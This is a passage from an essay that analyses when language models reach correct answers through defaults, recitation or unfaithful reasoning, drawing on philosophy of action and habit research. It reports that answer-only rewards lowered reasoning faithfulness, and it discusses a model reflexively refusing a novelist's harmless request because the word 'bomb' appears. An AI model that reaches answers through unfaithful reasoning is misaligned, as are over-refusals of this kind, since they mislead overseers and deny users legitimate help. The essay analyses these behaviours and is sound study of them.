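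With more than two possible answers, a default is usually right less often, but it can still account for many of the correct answers when a model does badly. In GSM-DC, for example, every answer is one of five digits. Yang and colleagues found entirely correct working in only 19% of Grok-3-Beta's solutions to the hardest problems. If the other 81% had ended in a fixed or random digit, and each digit was correct equally often, about 16% of all solutions would have had the right answer with faulty working, making up nearly half of the correct answers. For GPT-4.1, whose working was entirely correct only 2% of the time, the share would be about nine in ten. These estimates show only what chance could produce, because a solution with one small slip may still have reached its answer mostly by working through the problem.

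### Right answers with the wrong puzzle's reasoning

Readers in Malek and colleagues' study checked eight models' solutions to altered puzzles and found material from the original puzzle in 447 of them. Of those 447 solutions, 54 (12%) were still correct. The models produced 299 correct solutions in total, so about 18% of their correct solutions contained such material. The share varied by model. The material appeared in 13 of GPT-4o's 19 correct solutions, but in only 6 of o1's 58 and 4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.

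These 54 solutions aren't all cases where the default answer happened to be right. The readers marked unnecessary material as well as wrong material, so they would also have marked a solution that correctly solved an easy puzzle by a needlessly long method. Some edits may also have left the old answer correct, in which case a model could have recited it and been right. The published counts don't separate these cases.

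One of the 54 is o1's solution to the altered chameleon puzzle, with its 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Instead of letting the purple and yellow ones pair off, o1 used the kind of argument that solves the original. It called the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons P and Y, and defined

S = P + 2Y (mod 3)

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by three. No meeting changes S. When a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, for instance, P and Y each fall by one, so P + 2Y falls by three and the remainder stays the same. At the start, P + 2Y is 45, so S is 0. With all 47 chameleons purple, S would be 2. With all of them yellow it would be 1, and with all of them maroon it would be 0. From this o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon.

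The answer is right, but the argument shows only that the chameleons can't all turn purple or yellow. A matching value of S doesn't prove that any series of meetings leads to 47 maroon chameleons. Three yellow chameleons have the same S as three maroon ones, but they can never turn maroon because they are all the same colour.

o1's answer was only partly a default. The memorised answer to the puzzle is "no", but o1 applied a method from the original puzzle to the new numbers and answered "yes". With the original 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, S is 1 at the start and 0 for every single-colour ending, so the same method gives "no". The method gives the right answer for any starting numbers as long as at least two colours are present. So if the written solution reflects how o1 reached its answer, the answer depended on the details that matter, even though o1 left out a step of the proof.

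Gemini 1.5 Pro tried a similar argument on the same puzzle and reached the old answer. For an all-maroon population, it gave the remainder of 47 divided by three as 1 instead of 2, and so ruled out the only possible ending.

The wrong solutions to altered puzzles give a rough idea of how often models recite their answers to the originals. In 214 of the 776 attempts (28%), a model reproduced the original solution almost exactly and was wrong. Given the original puzzle, it would presumably have produced much the same text, which would usually have been correct. Since the eight models solved 78% of the originals on average, perhaps a third of those correct answers were recited.

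This estimate could be too high, because the people who altered the puzzles looked for changes that models would miss. It could also be too low, because a model that notices a change may still recite the familiar solution when the puzzle is unaltered. And a recited answer may not be a fallback if the model first recognised that the familiar solution applied.

### Remembered facts in place of the supplied text

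A model can also reach a correct answer by using a remembered fact instead of the text it was told to use. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) gave ten models questions with reference passages and required them to reason step by step using only those passages. People checked every step in 437 reasoning traces and marked a step as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or made a claim they didn't support. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer.

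In one example, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. According to the passages, he started at IF Brommapojkarna, but they don't give the club's location. One passage includes a hint about the city, a reference to another club as a "Stockholm rival". The model identified the link with Stockholm but relied on memory to decide, writing that Bromma is a district of the city. It correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

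Here the model used a remembered fact instead of the supplied text, and the two happened to match. But that fact only connected the club to its city, and the model still had to get from the player to the club and from the city to the airport. Changing the passages to place the club in Gothenburg would show how much the model depended on memory. A model that relied on memory would still answer Stockholm, which would now be wrong.

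The 49.5% also includes answers that have nothing to do with defaults. Another question used the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while calling it sound. A man had sold a bicycle with bad brakes while knowing very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first classified this as fraud, then corrected itself because he hadn't known about the brakes, and chose the right option. The trace counts as flawed because of the early mistake, but the answer was right because the model corrected it.

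Pham and colleagues had three language models judge a pool of 160,000 traces, then built the test set from difficult traces on which the judges disagreed, so the 49.5% isn't a general rate either. Some of the questions are multiple choice, so a guess will sometimes be right. The figure is the share of flawed traces that ended correctly, not the share of correct answers that had flawed traces.

Training may make such cases more common, because a reward for correct answers treats a default that happens to be right the same as an answer the model worked out. When Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters using such a reward, its answers improved but its average faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. The score fell less for a version with 8 billion parameters and rose slightly for one with 4 billion. When the reward also depended on the share of faithful steps,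 the smallest model's answers improved a little more and its faithfulness score rose to 74.6.

### Why two studies disagree about correct answers

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) reports that flawed reasoning accompanied 50% of Mistral-7B's correct answers, 55% of Llama-3-8B's and 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The questions covered school arithmetic, science, and facts that require combining several sources. Three language models scored each reasoning step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted a solution as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

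The figure was much lower for stronger models on harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They left out factual recall questions and, to reduce lucky guesses, used only questions with an exact answer. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false statement in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false statement.

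Most of the 24 errors did no harm. Eight were in lines of thought that the model was only exploring or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

One of these two concerned a mute on the bridge of a violin. Part of the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, although the question was about frequency. The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass.

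The other question was how many of a set of values from a physical theory lie below 14. The model wrongly treated the non-zero values as coming in identical pairs, and counted zero plus one pair, for a total of three. The total was correct because the two values in that pair, though different (about 11.79 and 11.85), are both below 14.

Both answers were right by luck, but neither looks like a default, because each written solution addresses the actual problem and contains an error that happened not to change the answer.

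The choice of models probably explains much of the gap between 16% and Advani's figures, since small models make more mistakes. The tasks also matter, because a lucky guess is more likely on Advani's multiple-choice science questions than on a physics question with an exact answer.

The two studies also define a flaw differently. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement, even if the model later corrects it, but not a plausible claim that lacks a justification. Under Advani's rule, a four-step solution is flawed if one step is wrong or two are partly flawed. The biggest difference is that Yeadon and colleagues also checked how each error affected the conclusion, which left only two of the 24. Advani didn't, so the 50–69% may include many harmless slips.

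The arithmetic results suggest that it does. Advani found flawed reasoning in 55% of correct answers to school arithmetic problems, averaged over the three models. The answer to such a problem could be almost any number, so a seriously wrong calculation would rarely produce the right one. So either many of the flaws were minor, the judges marked sound steps as wrong, or the answers didn't depend on the written steps. The judges agreed substantially on the 500 steps Advani checked (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but they could have agreed because they share a bias.

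The physics figures are uncertain for other reasons. Among the cases that both covered, the human and AI reviews agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24 labels. The reviewers also had access to the correct answers, which could have made them overlook small errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Giving automatic checkers the correct answer had a similar effect. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. With it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. They caught about 8 points fewer of the 24 with correct final answers, though that difference could be due to chance.

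In another test, seven of the checkers received a solution's wrong answer labelled as correct. They flagged errors 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning was the same. Giving a checker the correct answer may therefore make it harder to detect a default answer that happens to be right, because the two always match.

### Does flawed reasoning show that the model fell back?

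A flawed trace is weak evidence of a fallback, because the written steps may not have produced the answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish between a step that is faithful to the supplied text and one that is faithful to the model's internal process, and their annotators judged only faithfulness to the text. Whether a step agrees with the text doesn't establish whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

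In Advani's opening example, a model has to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and then writes "80 × 0.2 = 12". The correct answer is 12, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written calculation can't explain the answer. The network might have worked out 15% of 80 correctly and then explained it badly. Or it might have produced 12 because that number often appears in similar exercises, which would be a coinciding default. The trace would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

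The objection is weaker for long solutions. A model that needs many steps to solve a physics problem uses the text it has already written as input for the next step, so an error in that text is more likely to have affected the result. But even a trace that reflects the model's process can be poor for reasons unrelated to defaults. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an AI search agent's answer was correct but its process score was low, or the reverse. Some of the correct answers came from unsupported shortcuts, and others came from agents that searched more than they needed to.

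Counts of flawed traces can also leave out default answers that happen to be right, because a model may remember an answer and then write a sound derivation for it. Any such solutions to the physics questions would be among the 130 in which Yeadon and colleagues found a correct answer and no error.

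## Is a default answer that happens to be right a case of deviant causation?

A language model that falls back on a correct default resembles Davidson's climber, who wants to loosen his grip and then does so out of nervousness. His case is a puzzle only because his own want and belief caused the slip. If a falling stone had hit his hand and made him let go, he would have got what he wanted by coincidence, and nobody would think he had acted. Whether a default that happens to be right is a case of deviant causation therefore depends first on what part the goal played in producing it.

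### Idle, disruptive and cueing goals

In the gift-card example, the story about a cousin's wedding disrupts the model's computation, and the model falls back on "walk". The goal of buying a gift card had no influence on the answer, and the model would also have said "walk" to someone who wanted to wash a car. The answer fits the goal by coincidence, as does the slip caused by a stone.

A goal can also cause the fallback. Suppose the user leaves out the wedding and writes, "I don't want to fail to avoid being without a gift card from the car wash 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The four negative expressions cancel out, so the user wants a gift card. But the sentence might be tangled enough to disrupt the computation that would have connected the errand to the choice of transport, and the model would again fall back on "walk". The goal would then be disruptive, because its wording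 triggered the fallback that produced a fitting answer.

A disruptive goal fits the structure that Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, describes for the hardest cases of deviance. In these cases, a mental state that makes an action reasonable causes an intermediate state, typically one that undermines control, such as severe nervousness. The intermediate state then causes a movement that would have counted as the action if it had been caused differently. In the tangled prompt, the stated goal corresponds to the climber's want and belief, the disruption corresponds to his nervousness, and the answer "walk" corresponds to the loosening of his grip.

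The match is imperfect, because the climber fully understands his wish and is unnerved by the thought of dropping a man, whereas the tangled sentence disrupts the model only through its wording. Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* describes the usual pattern of basic deviance, in which thinking about an act unsettles a person and being unsettled produces the behaviour. In one example, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man at a party has to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery, but when the moment comes, his hands tremble from nerves and the drink spills.

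A closer counterpart for a language model would be a novelist asking for one line of dialogue in which a fictional chat assistant refuses to help build a bomb. The mention of a bomb might make the real assistant refuse, whatever else the request contains, and reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This refusal happens to be the line the novelist wanted.

In other cases, the wording of the goal brings up a memorised answer directly. A user might ask how to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the user and one of the three, when the wolf can't be left alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. The well-known solution begins by taking the goat across. A model trained on many copies of this puzzle may give the solution without working anything out. A cueing goal of this kind is certainly one of the causes of the answer, but whether it guides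 the answer is open to dispute.

When a distractor caused a fallback in the earlier experiments, the goal was probably idle, because the researchers mostly put the irrelevant text in separate sentences and left the question unchanged. Famous puzzles in their original form are more likely to involve cueing goals. To demonstrate a disruptive goal, researchers would have to state the same goal both plainly and in a distracting way, and show that the distracting version makes the model give the default answer more often, including on items where the default is wrong.

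Yan and colleagues came fairly close to this when they told models to take problems literally, which made the models less accurate on unaltered problems. But the models often went wrong by applying the instruction too strictly rather than by falling back on a default answer.

The philosophers discussed below developed their accounts for human action. This section extends those accounts to language models, and the philosophers might reject the resulting verdicts.

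### Would the answer have changed?

Frankfurt (1978) holds that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) defends this view against causal theories. In Frankfurt's example, a driver's car is coasting downhill. He is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he still guides the car because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and can do so more or less effectively.

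Frankfurt's view could also apply to a memorised answer. Suppose a model recites the solution to the river puzzle, but another part of the network would have overridden the recitation if the boat had been big enough to carry everything at once. With the ordinary boat, the recited answer is correct, so nothing overrides it. On Frankfurt's view, the goal would guide this answer even though the model never worked it out. If nothing in the network would have overridden the recitation, the goal would not guide the answer, which would be right only because the puzzle happened to use the ordinary boat.

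The altered riddles give some idea of how often such corrections occur. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recite the same number of the original riddles, but Gemini did much better on the altered ones. If both models recite their answers to the originals, Gemini's recitations are more likely to be guided in Frankfurt's sense.

On Frankfurt's view, the answer to the tangled errand is unguided because the disruption disables the computation that could have corrected it. The view also allows a goal to guide an answer without contributing to it on a particular occasion. The goal in the wedding prompt did not contribute either, but it would have made no difference even if "walk" had been the wrong advice.

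The philosopher Alfred Mele objected that guidance depends on the mental causes Frankfurt wanted to do without. The driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only because he has some desire or intention about it, and it is natural to say that this causes him to let the car coast. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home. Coasting doesn't interfere with that, so he leaves the car alone without intending to coast. Both versions require a language model to have something that encodes the goal, because otherwise there would be no standard for whether an answer needs correcting.

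Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism that can't be identified with the person. It isn't obvious where to draw this line in a language model, since whatever overrides a recited answer is one mechanism among many. His account may therefore help separate guided outputs from unguided ones without showing that the model itself acts.

Other philosophers kept the causal theory but added a condition about how the movement would have varied. John Bishop (1989), quoted in Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021), held that an agent exercises control only if the behaviour would have differed to match the intention over "a sufficiently wide range of differences" in what the agent intended. Christopher Peacocke had proposed a stricter condition in 1979, called differential explanation. As Shepherd describes it, a one-to-one function must connect intentions with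 behaviour, so any two different intentions would lead to different behaviour.

Erasmus Mayr objected to the one-to-one condition with an example from Scott Sehon. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, but he might have moved it at the same speed if he had been aiming for 69 or 71. He still moves his arm intentionally. The condition would cause even more trouble for questions with only two possible answers, because a well-guided model will often give the same answer for different goals. For example, it should advise walking whether someone wants to buy a gift card or post a letter.

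Bishop's condition avoids this difficulty because it can allow the answer to stay the same when different goals call for the same answer. It also clearly implies that the model's answer to the tangled errand is not under control, because the model would still have said "walk" if the user had wanted to wash the car and had written an equally tangled sentence.

The novelist's request is harder to classify. The output varies with the goal to some extent, since a request for a poem about spring would have produced a poem. But the assistant might have given the same flat refusal if the novelist had wanted the fictional assistant to agree, or to refuse in rhyme. Whether the output is sensitive enough to the goal depends on how wide a range of goals we consider.

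The same problem arises for a model that has memorised the answers to a thousand famous puzzles. Its answer changes, as it should, when the user replaces the river puzzle with the chameleon puzzle, but not when the user only enlarges the boat. The model is sensitive to which puzzle it receives but not to its details, and Bishop's phrase doesn't specify which kind of sensitivity matters. For solving puzzles, it should be sensitivity to the details, because they determine whether the memorised answer is correct.

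Mayr gives another example that even the looser condition doesn't handle easily. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. A second man can't wiggle his, but he intends to, and his intention makes them wiggle through a deviant causal chain. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and neither man could have produced a different wiggle, so varying the intention doesn't reveal any difference between them. Shepherd replies that we should look at more occasions, since only the first man could do it again.

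### When success is easy

Shepherd also argues that an agent can exercise control without being sensitive to other goals. He imagines someone who could carry out a plan well in many circumstances but couldn't carry out any slightly different plan. A comparable network would have learned only to add, and would still add when the user told it to subtract. Under Bishop's condition, even its correct sums would not be under control.

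Shepherd's own account keeps the plan the same and varies the circumstances, starting from the actual situation, including the agent's condition at the time. Relative to the resulting set of circumstances, a plan causes behaviour non-deviantly if it meets three conditions. The behaviour must fit the plan about as well as the agent normally manages across the set, the causal route must lead to that degree of fit often enough, and the plan must be one of the causes, which excludes goals that the agent has but that don't affect the behaviour.

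Whether a disruptive goal causes a right answer deviantly depends on which circumstances we include. Suppose the goal is always to say whether a statement is true, and a confusingly worded instruction makes a model answer "False" every time. The route from the instruction to the answer succeeds 90% of the time if 90 of the 100 statements in a test are false, but only half the time if 50 are. The same default could therefore count as non-deviant on one test and deviant on the other, although the network does the same thing in both. If we include only repetitions of a single false statement, the route never fails.

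Shepherd accepts that deviance is relative to circumstances, and that a success can be non-deviant because it is easy. In one of his examples, an angel with almost no control over its movements is balancing on the head of a pin, where any movement will make it fall. Whenever it intends to fall, the intention produces some random movement and the angel falls, which Shepherd counts as non-deviant. On a test made up almost entirely of congruent items, a default answer succeeds nearly as easily as the angel does.

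In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021), Sarah Paul objected that this makes many of the standard examples non-deviant, because the climber and the man at the party can both succeed with a single tremor. Shepherd replied that those stories leave the circumstances vague, so readers compare the accident with a more controlled way of doing the same thing, which the agent may have planned. If the plan doesn't include any particular way of succeeding, he thinks an easy success doesn't fall short of it.

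On this reply, the wording of the prompt matters. A model asked to work out whether a statement is true doesn't carry out the plan by falling back on "False", even when "False" is correct. If the user asks only for "True" or "False", a reliable default might carry out the plan without deviance on Shepherd's account. Most users probably want the model to consider the statement, but they rarely say so.

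Kim Frost objected in the same discussion that intentional action doesn't always require much control. Frost imagines someone with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires spasmodically into a dark room, hoping to kill a person inside. If a bullet kills the victim, Frost argues, this is intentional murder, however unlikely it was to succeed. Shepherd replied that moral judgements shouldn't decide what counts as an intentional action.

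Frost's objection matters for language models because a guided route can be less reliable than a default. A weak model might approach a very hard problem in the right way and solve it only 4% of the time, while a default answer on an easier test might be right 90% of the time. Shepherd's account can partly allow for this, because he holds that a rare success is non-deviant, though also lucky, if it came about in the same way as the agent's failures. But his account still gives no reason to regard the default that is right 90% of the time as less controlled.

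Frost also suspects that choosing the circumstances already requires some knowledge of which cases are deviant. Similarly, researchers who test a model on items where the default is wrong have already decided that it should be able to answer them correctly if the goal really guides its answers.

### What the goal is about and how it is worded

Paul suggests that deviance depends on how the content of the plan explains the movement. The climber's thought of loosening his hold makes the movement reasonable, but he lets go because the thought unnerves him. In the novelist's prompt, the request for a refusal makes the output reasonable, but the mention of a bomb might produce it. Changing one element at a time could show which matters. If the assistant still writes a suitable refusal when the fictional request is for a second dessert, the novelist's instruction is enough to produce one. If the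 assistant refuses even when the novelist asks for a fictional assistant who agrees to help with the bomb, the mention of a bomb is enough. Both could be true, in which case the original output had two sufficient causes.

Schlosser proposed a related condition in 2007. He requires the mental state to cause a basic action in virtue of its content, which is what the state represents. A basic action is one that a person performs directly, such as moving a hand. He argued that this condition makes basic deviance no harder to deal with than consequential deviance.

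The usual approach to consequential deviance compares what happened with what the agent planned. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man intended to kill the victim with the bullet, so this killing wasn't intentional. This approach relies on the content of the intention, and Schlosser uses content to deal with the climber as well. The climber's want and belief make him nervous, and the nervousness, which has no content of its own, makes his hand open. The content of the want and belief therefore doesn't explain why this particular movement occurred.

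The tangled errand fits this condition well. The same goal would not have disrupted anything if it had been stated plainly, so the wording rather than the content caused the fallback.

Di Nucci objects that the content does help to explain the climber's movement. An intention to have a drink after the climb would hardly have made him nervous, and nervousness can make people lose their grip. The objection applies to the novelist's request, where the content of the goal explains the refusal, but not to the tangled errand. Schlosser could borrow Paul's distinction and require the content to have its effect through whatever makes the output reasonable, which would exclude a refusal produced only by the mention of a bomb.

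For cueing goals, the question is whether the model gives the memorised answer in response to the problem or to its familiar appearance. Models did better when Malek and colleagues retold altered puzzles with unfamiliar stories, so familiar words and stories had led to some of the wrong answers. The story is part of the content in a broad sense, but it doesn't make an answer correct. If the same familiarity produces a correct answer to an original puzzle, that answer also fails Schlosser's condition, at least once we add Paul's distinction.

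Schlosser has to allow some causal steps that have no content, because an intention can only move a hand through events in the brain and muscles. He answers that these events belong to a lower level of explanation, whereas nervousness belongs to the same level as intentions and actions. This answer works for people because everyday psychology already treats nervousness as something that happens to a person. Language models have no equally familiar level of description. A disruption and an ordinary step in the computation are both changes in the numbers inside a network, so a researcher who wants to call only the disruption an intervening event needs a further reason.

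Torbjörn Tännsjö challenges Schlosser's condition with the example of kicking a ball, where many of the leg movements are not responses to the content of the person's wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, and that a part of an action can't be one of its causes.

A similar point applies to memorised steps in a longer answer. A model working out the price of three theatre tickets at 4 dollars each may retrieve 12 from memory when it multiplies 3 by 4. If the goal determined that the model should multiply those two numbers, the memorised product is part of a guided answer. A model that answered 12 because many ticket problems have that answer would be giving a default answer.

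### Does "the right way" need a definition?

Davidson thought that nobody could say exactly how an attitude must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. Keil defends this view in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Stating the conditions in full would mean stating a strict law that an action of a certain type always follows when they hold, and Davidson denied that strict laws connect mental states with physical events. Keil also doesn't think Peacocke's and Bishop's conditions can rescue the original causal theory. That theory treats causation as a relation between particular events, which doesn't include facts about what would have happened if the intention had been different.

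A language model's parameters and prompt together fix the probability of every next token, but these exact rules only relate numbers to numbers. A law about goals and answers would also have to specify which numerical states count as having a goal, and Davidson would expect that this cannot be done exactly.

Keil himself proposes that people can identify deviance only afterwards. He compares an intention to a novel. Flaubert doesn't mention whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one. An intention also leaves details open, but actual events always settle them. The gunman had no thoughts about wild pigs beforehand, but once he learns what happened, he can truthfully say that he didn't mean to kill the victim like that. For Keil, a causal chain is deviant if it departs from the course of events that would have fitted the intention as the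 agent specifies it in retrospect.

The agent can't make up this specification freely. Keil holds that it must match what the agent would have said beforehand if someone had foreseen the complication and asked about it. He adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known what was going to happen. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand on its way into the net would have taken the same shot, so he still scores intentionally.

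A user could apply this test to the gift-card answer. Someone who had known the model would ignore the errand would probably have asked differently or asked someone else. The user asked the question intentionally and got suitable advice in an unexpected way, so from the user's point of view this is consequential deviance. To find basic deviance in the model, we would need the model's own retrospective judgement. But asking a model what it meant produces another generated answer, which could also be a default.

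Researchers who search a network's internal workings for signs of fallback must first decide which answers are fallbacks. Keil makes a similar point about the hope that physiologists will find the right kind of causation in the brain and philosophers can leave the details to them. Mele suggested, for example, that the climber's motor control system shows an abnormality that physiologists could identify. Keil answers that someone must decide which cases are deviant before anyone can look for what they have in common physically, and that this may turn out to be a long list of unrelated conditions. A label default and a memorised riddle may likewise look quite different inside the network.

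Adding more steps between the intention and the movement may not rule out deviant causation either. In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen considers theories in which an intention works through a motor representation, which represents the movements in detail. Chen imagines that John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but stress gives him cramps that lower him smoothly onto one knee. The movement matches his intention and his motor representation, but he kneels by accident.

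A reasoning trace could fail in the same way. It might restate the goal correctly and agree with the final answer even though a default produced that answer. Being right about the goal and agreeing with the answer would not show that the trace influenced the answer.

Di Nucci concludes from such difficulties that philosophers should give up the causal theory and define action in terms of control. He argues that deviant cases seem wrong to us because the agent lacks control in all of them. A more detailed plan doesn't supply that control. If the gunman's plan specifies a shot to the chest, the bullet could still hit a protective vest and knock the victim onto a knife. According to Di Nucci, even a perfect match between plan and outcome isn't enough. In another of his examples, Ian fires a bullet, and an invisible superhero steers it along exactly the path Ian had planned. Di Nucci says the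 superhero does the killing, because Ian doesn't control the bullet. A chat service could produce a similar case if a second program corrected the model's wrong answers before the user saw them.

On Di Nucci's view, the difference between idle and disruptive goals matters much less, because the model lacks control over its answer in both cases, even though only the disruptive goal was a cause. His proposal's weakness is that it leaves control largely unexplained. He mentions some existing theories that might explain it but doesn't develop one. He also accepts that causal mechanisms may make up guidance, so anyone looking for control in a network would still have to study how the goal affects the output. Giving up the causal theory would therefore change the definition of action more than it would change the research.

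Tännsjö draws a more modest conclusion. In a passage that Schlosser quotes, he writes that each type of action "carries its own criteria of rightness with respect to causal chains". The climber has to control the movements of his hands, but someone kicking a ball doesn't have to control every movement of the legs. Philosophers can therefore deal with each kind of case separately, without needing a general criterion.

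This approach suits language models well because the same kind of retrieval can be appropriate for one question and deviant for another. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, retrieving "Warsaw" from memory is the right way to answer, so it is no defect for the goal to act as a cue. But the answer to an arithmetic problem should depend on the numbers, and advice about transport should depend on the errand.

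Schlosser objects that Tännsjö never states the requirements for any particular type of action, and assumes we have a clear enough sense of them. That may be enough for kicking a ball, which most people have done or watched many times. But people have much less experience of how language models arrive at answers, and a fluent, correct answer may seem guided even when it is a default. For models, someone would have to write down the requirements for each task, including which details of the prompt the answer must depend on.

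## Can a default learned in training still count as guided by the goal?

A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking doesn't stop by luck, because the driver practised braking for a purpose until it became automatic. One could defend a language model's defaults in the same way. Training made "walk" the likely answer for short distances because walking usually suits people with a short way to go. When the model recommends walking to someone who wants a gift card, the answer fits the errand because of this history, not by luck. Goals like the user's shaped the default, and in that sense they guided the answer, even if a distractor kept the model from considering this errand.

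Human habits are a good test of this argument because psychologists have studied how much a habit still depends on the goals that first produced it.

### How habits outlive their goals

*A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes a habit as a learned tendency to repeat a past response in the setting where it usually occurred. Someone might at first buy a newspaper with their morning coffee because they want the news. After enough repetitions, the sight of the barista can trigger the purchase whether or not they want the news. Such repetition is common. In studies where people noted every hour what they were doing, about 45% of the behaviours they listed were ones they repeated in the same place almost every day.

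On this account, people repeat a response because of a goal, the repetition links the response to the setting, and the setting then triggers the response directly. The habit often still serves the original goal, but it doesn't need that goal to occur. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, call such habits "goal aligned". For example, always fastening a seatbelt makes a person safer, but they don't need to think of safety, even unconsciously, each time they reach for the belt.

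Some of the best evidence comes from rats. A rat that has recently learned to press a bar for food soon stops if researchers make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill first, but a rat with much longer training keeps pressing. Similarly, a rat with moderate training in a maze can find the food from a new starting point, but after extended training it makes the turns that worked from the old starting point and misses the food. As long as the rat is hungry and starts in the usual place, nobody can tell from its route whether it is guided by the goal or by habit.

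People can also keep up a useful habit without the goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe an experiment in which hungry participants practised choosing carrots until the choice was habitual. They kept choosing carrots when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their automatic attitudes to the two foods.

### Good and bad habits under strain

If a setting can trigger a habit without a goal, anything that weakens deliberate control should make people fall back on good and bad habits alike. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013), in *How Do People Adhere to Goals When Willpower Is Low?*, tested this prediction in five studies.

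The first study followed 65 students for ten weeks. The researchers measured how strong the students' habits were for particular breakfast foods, coffee additions and newspaper sections, then compared two weeks full of exams with two weeks without any. They counted how often each student did each thing, from zero to two times. The average count for strong bad habits, such as eating pastries, rose from 0.55 in ordinary weeks to 1.05 in exam weeks. For strong good habits, such as eating cereal or reading the local news, it rose from 0.28 to 0.43. Weak habits of both kinds hardly changed. The analysis left out two newspaper sections that almost nobody read during exams. With those included, the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

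In the second study, 72 students each chose two personal goals and listed actions that helped or hindered those goals, such as going to the gym or staying in bed. On two of the four days, they had to use their weaker hand for everyday tasks like opening doors, which takes continual self-control. On those days they acted on their strong habits more often, both helpful and harmful, although the increase in helpful ones was borderline significant (p = 0.051).

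On days of strain, the students shifted from less habitual actions to more habitual ones, but a researcher who counted only successes would have concluded that the strain made no difference. The students performed their helpful actions 56% of the time on both kinds of day. They performed the harmful ones 52% of the time on days of strain and 48% on other days, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, a model can fall back on a default without its scores on congruent items showing it.

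In the third study, 59 business students chose one healthy and one unhealthy snack, either before or after a two-hour exam. Neal and colleagues estimated that having just taken the exam raised the chance of choosing a strongly habitual snack by 21 percentage points for healthy snacks and 28 for unhealthy ones, compared with 2 points for the least habitual snacks. In the fourth study, 134 people recruited online wrote about the previous day, some under a rule against repeating any word, and then picked a snack. The rule raised the chance of a strongly habitual choice by 31 points for healthy snacks and 32 for unhealthy ones, and of a weakly habitual choice by less than 1 point. Participants' reports that they had picked their usual snack without thinking accounted for part of the effect.

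These estimates are probably too high. The published equations treat the chance that someone not under strain chooses a snack as the same however habitual that snack is for them. But people choose their usual snacks more often even without strain, so some of the 21 to 32 points may reflect that ordinary preference. The tests of the effect itself accounted for this preference and were significant in both studies.

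In the fifth study, a survey of 164 students, those who generally had less self-control spent a larger share of their exam preparation on their most habitual study methods. This is only a correlation, and it provides no evidence about bad habits, because all the methods were ways of studying.

### What the failed replications change

Neal and colleagues explained their results by ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs low with use. Large replications have since cast doubt on it. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* reports on an attempt by 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, that called the effect's existence into question. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found a very small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants. In the largest of the three, *A Multisite Preregistered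 Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs and colleagues (2021) collected data from 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3.

These projects measured self-control after a demanding task, not habits, so they don't directly contradict Neal and colleagues. But they do make the fourth study's result hard to believe as reported. If such tasks barely affect self-control, a three-minute writing exercise is unlikely to shift people's choice of snacks by 30 points.

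The exam studies are less exposed to this problem because exams affect people in several ways. They cause stress and take up time, and the business students were much hungrier after theirs (4.3 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.5), though the result held when the researchers controlled for hunger. So it remains plausible that people under strain rely more on their habits, good and bad, but the evidence is only suggestive. A draining resource is probably the wrong explanation, but Wood and Neal's account of habits doesn't depend on it, and neither do the rat experiments.

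### Slips of the mind

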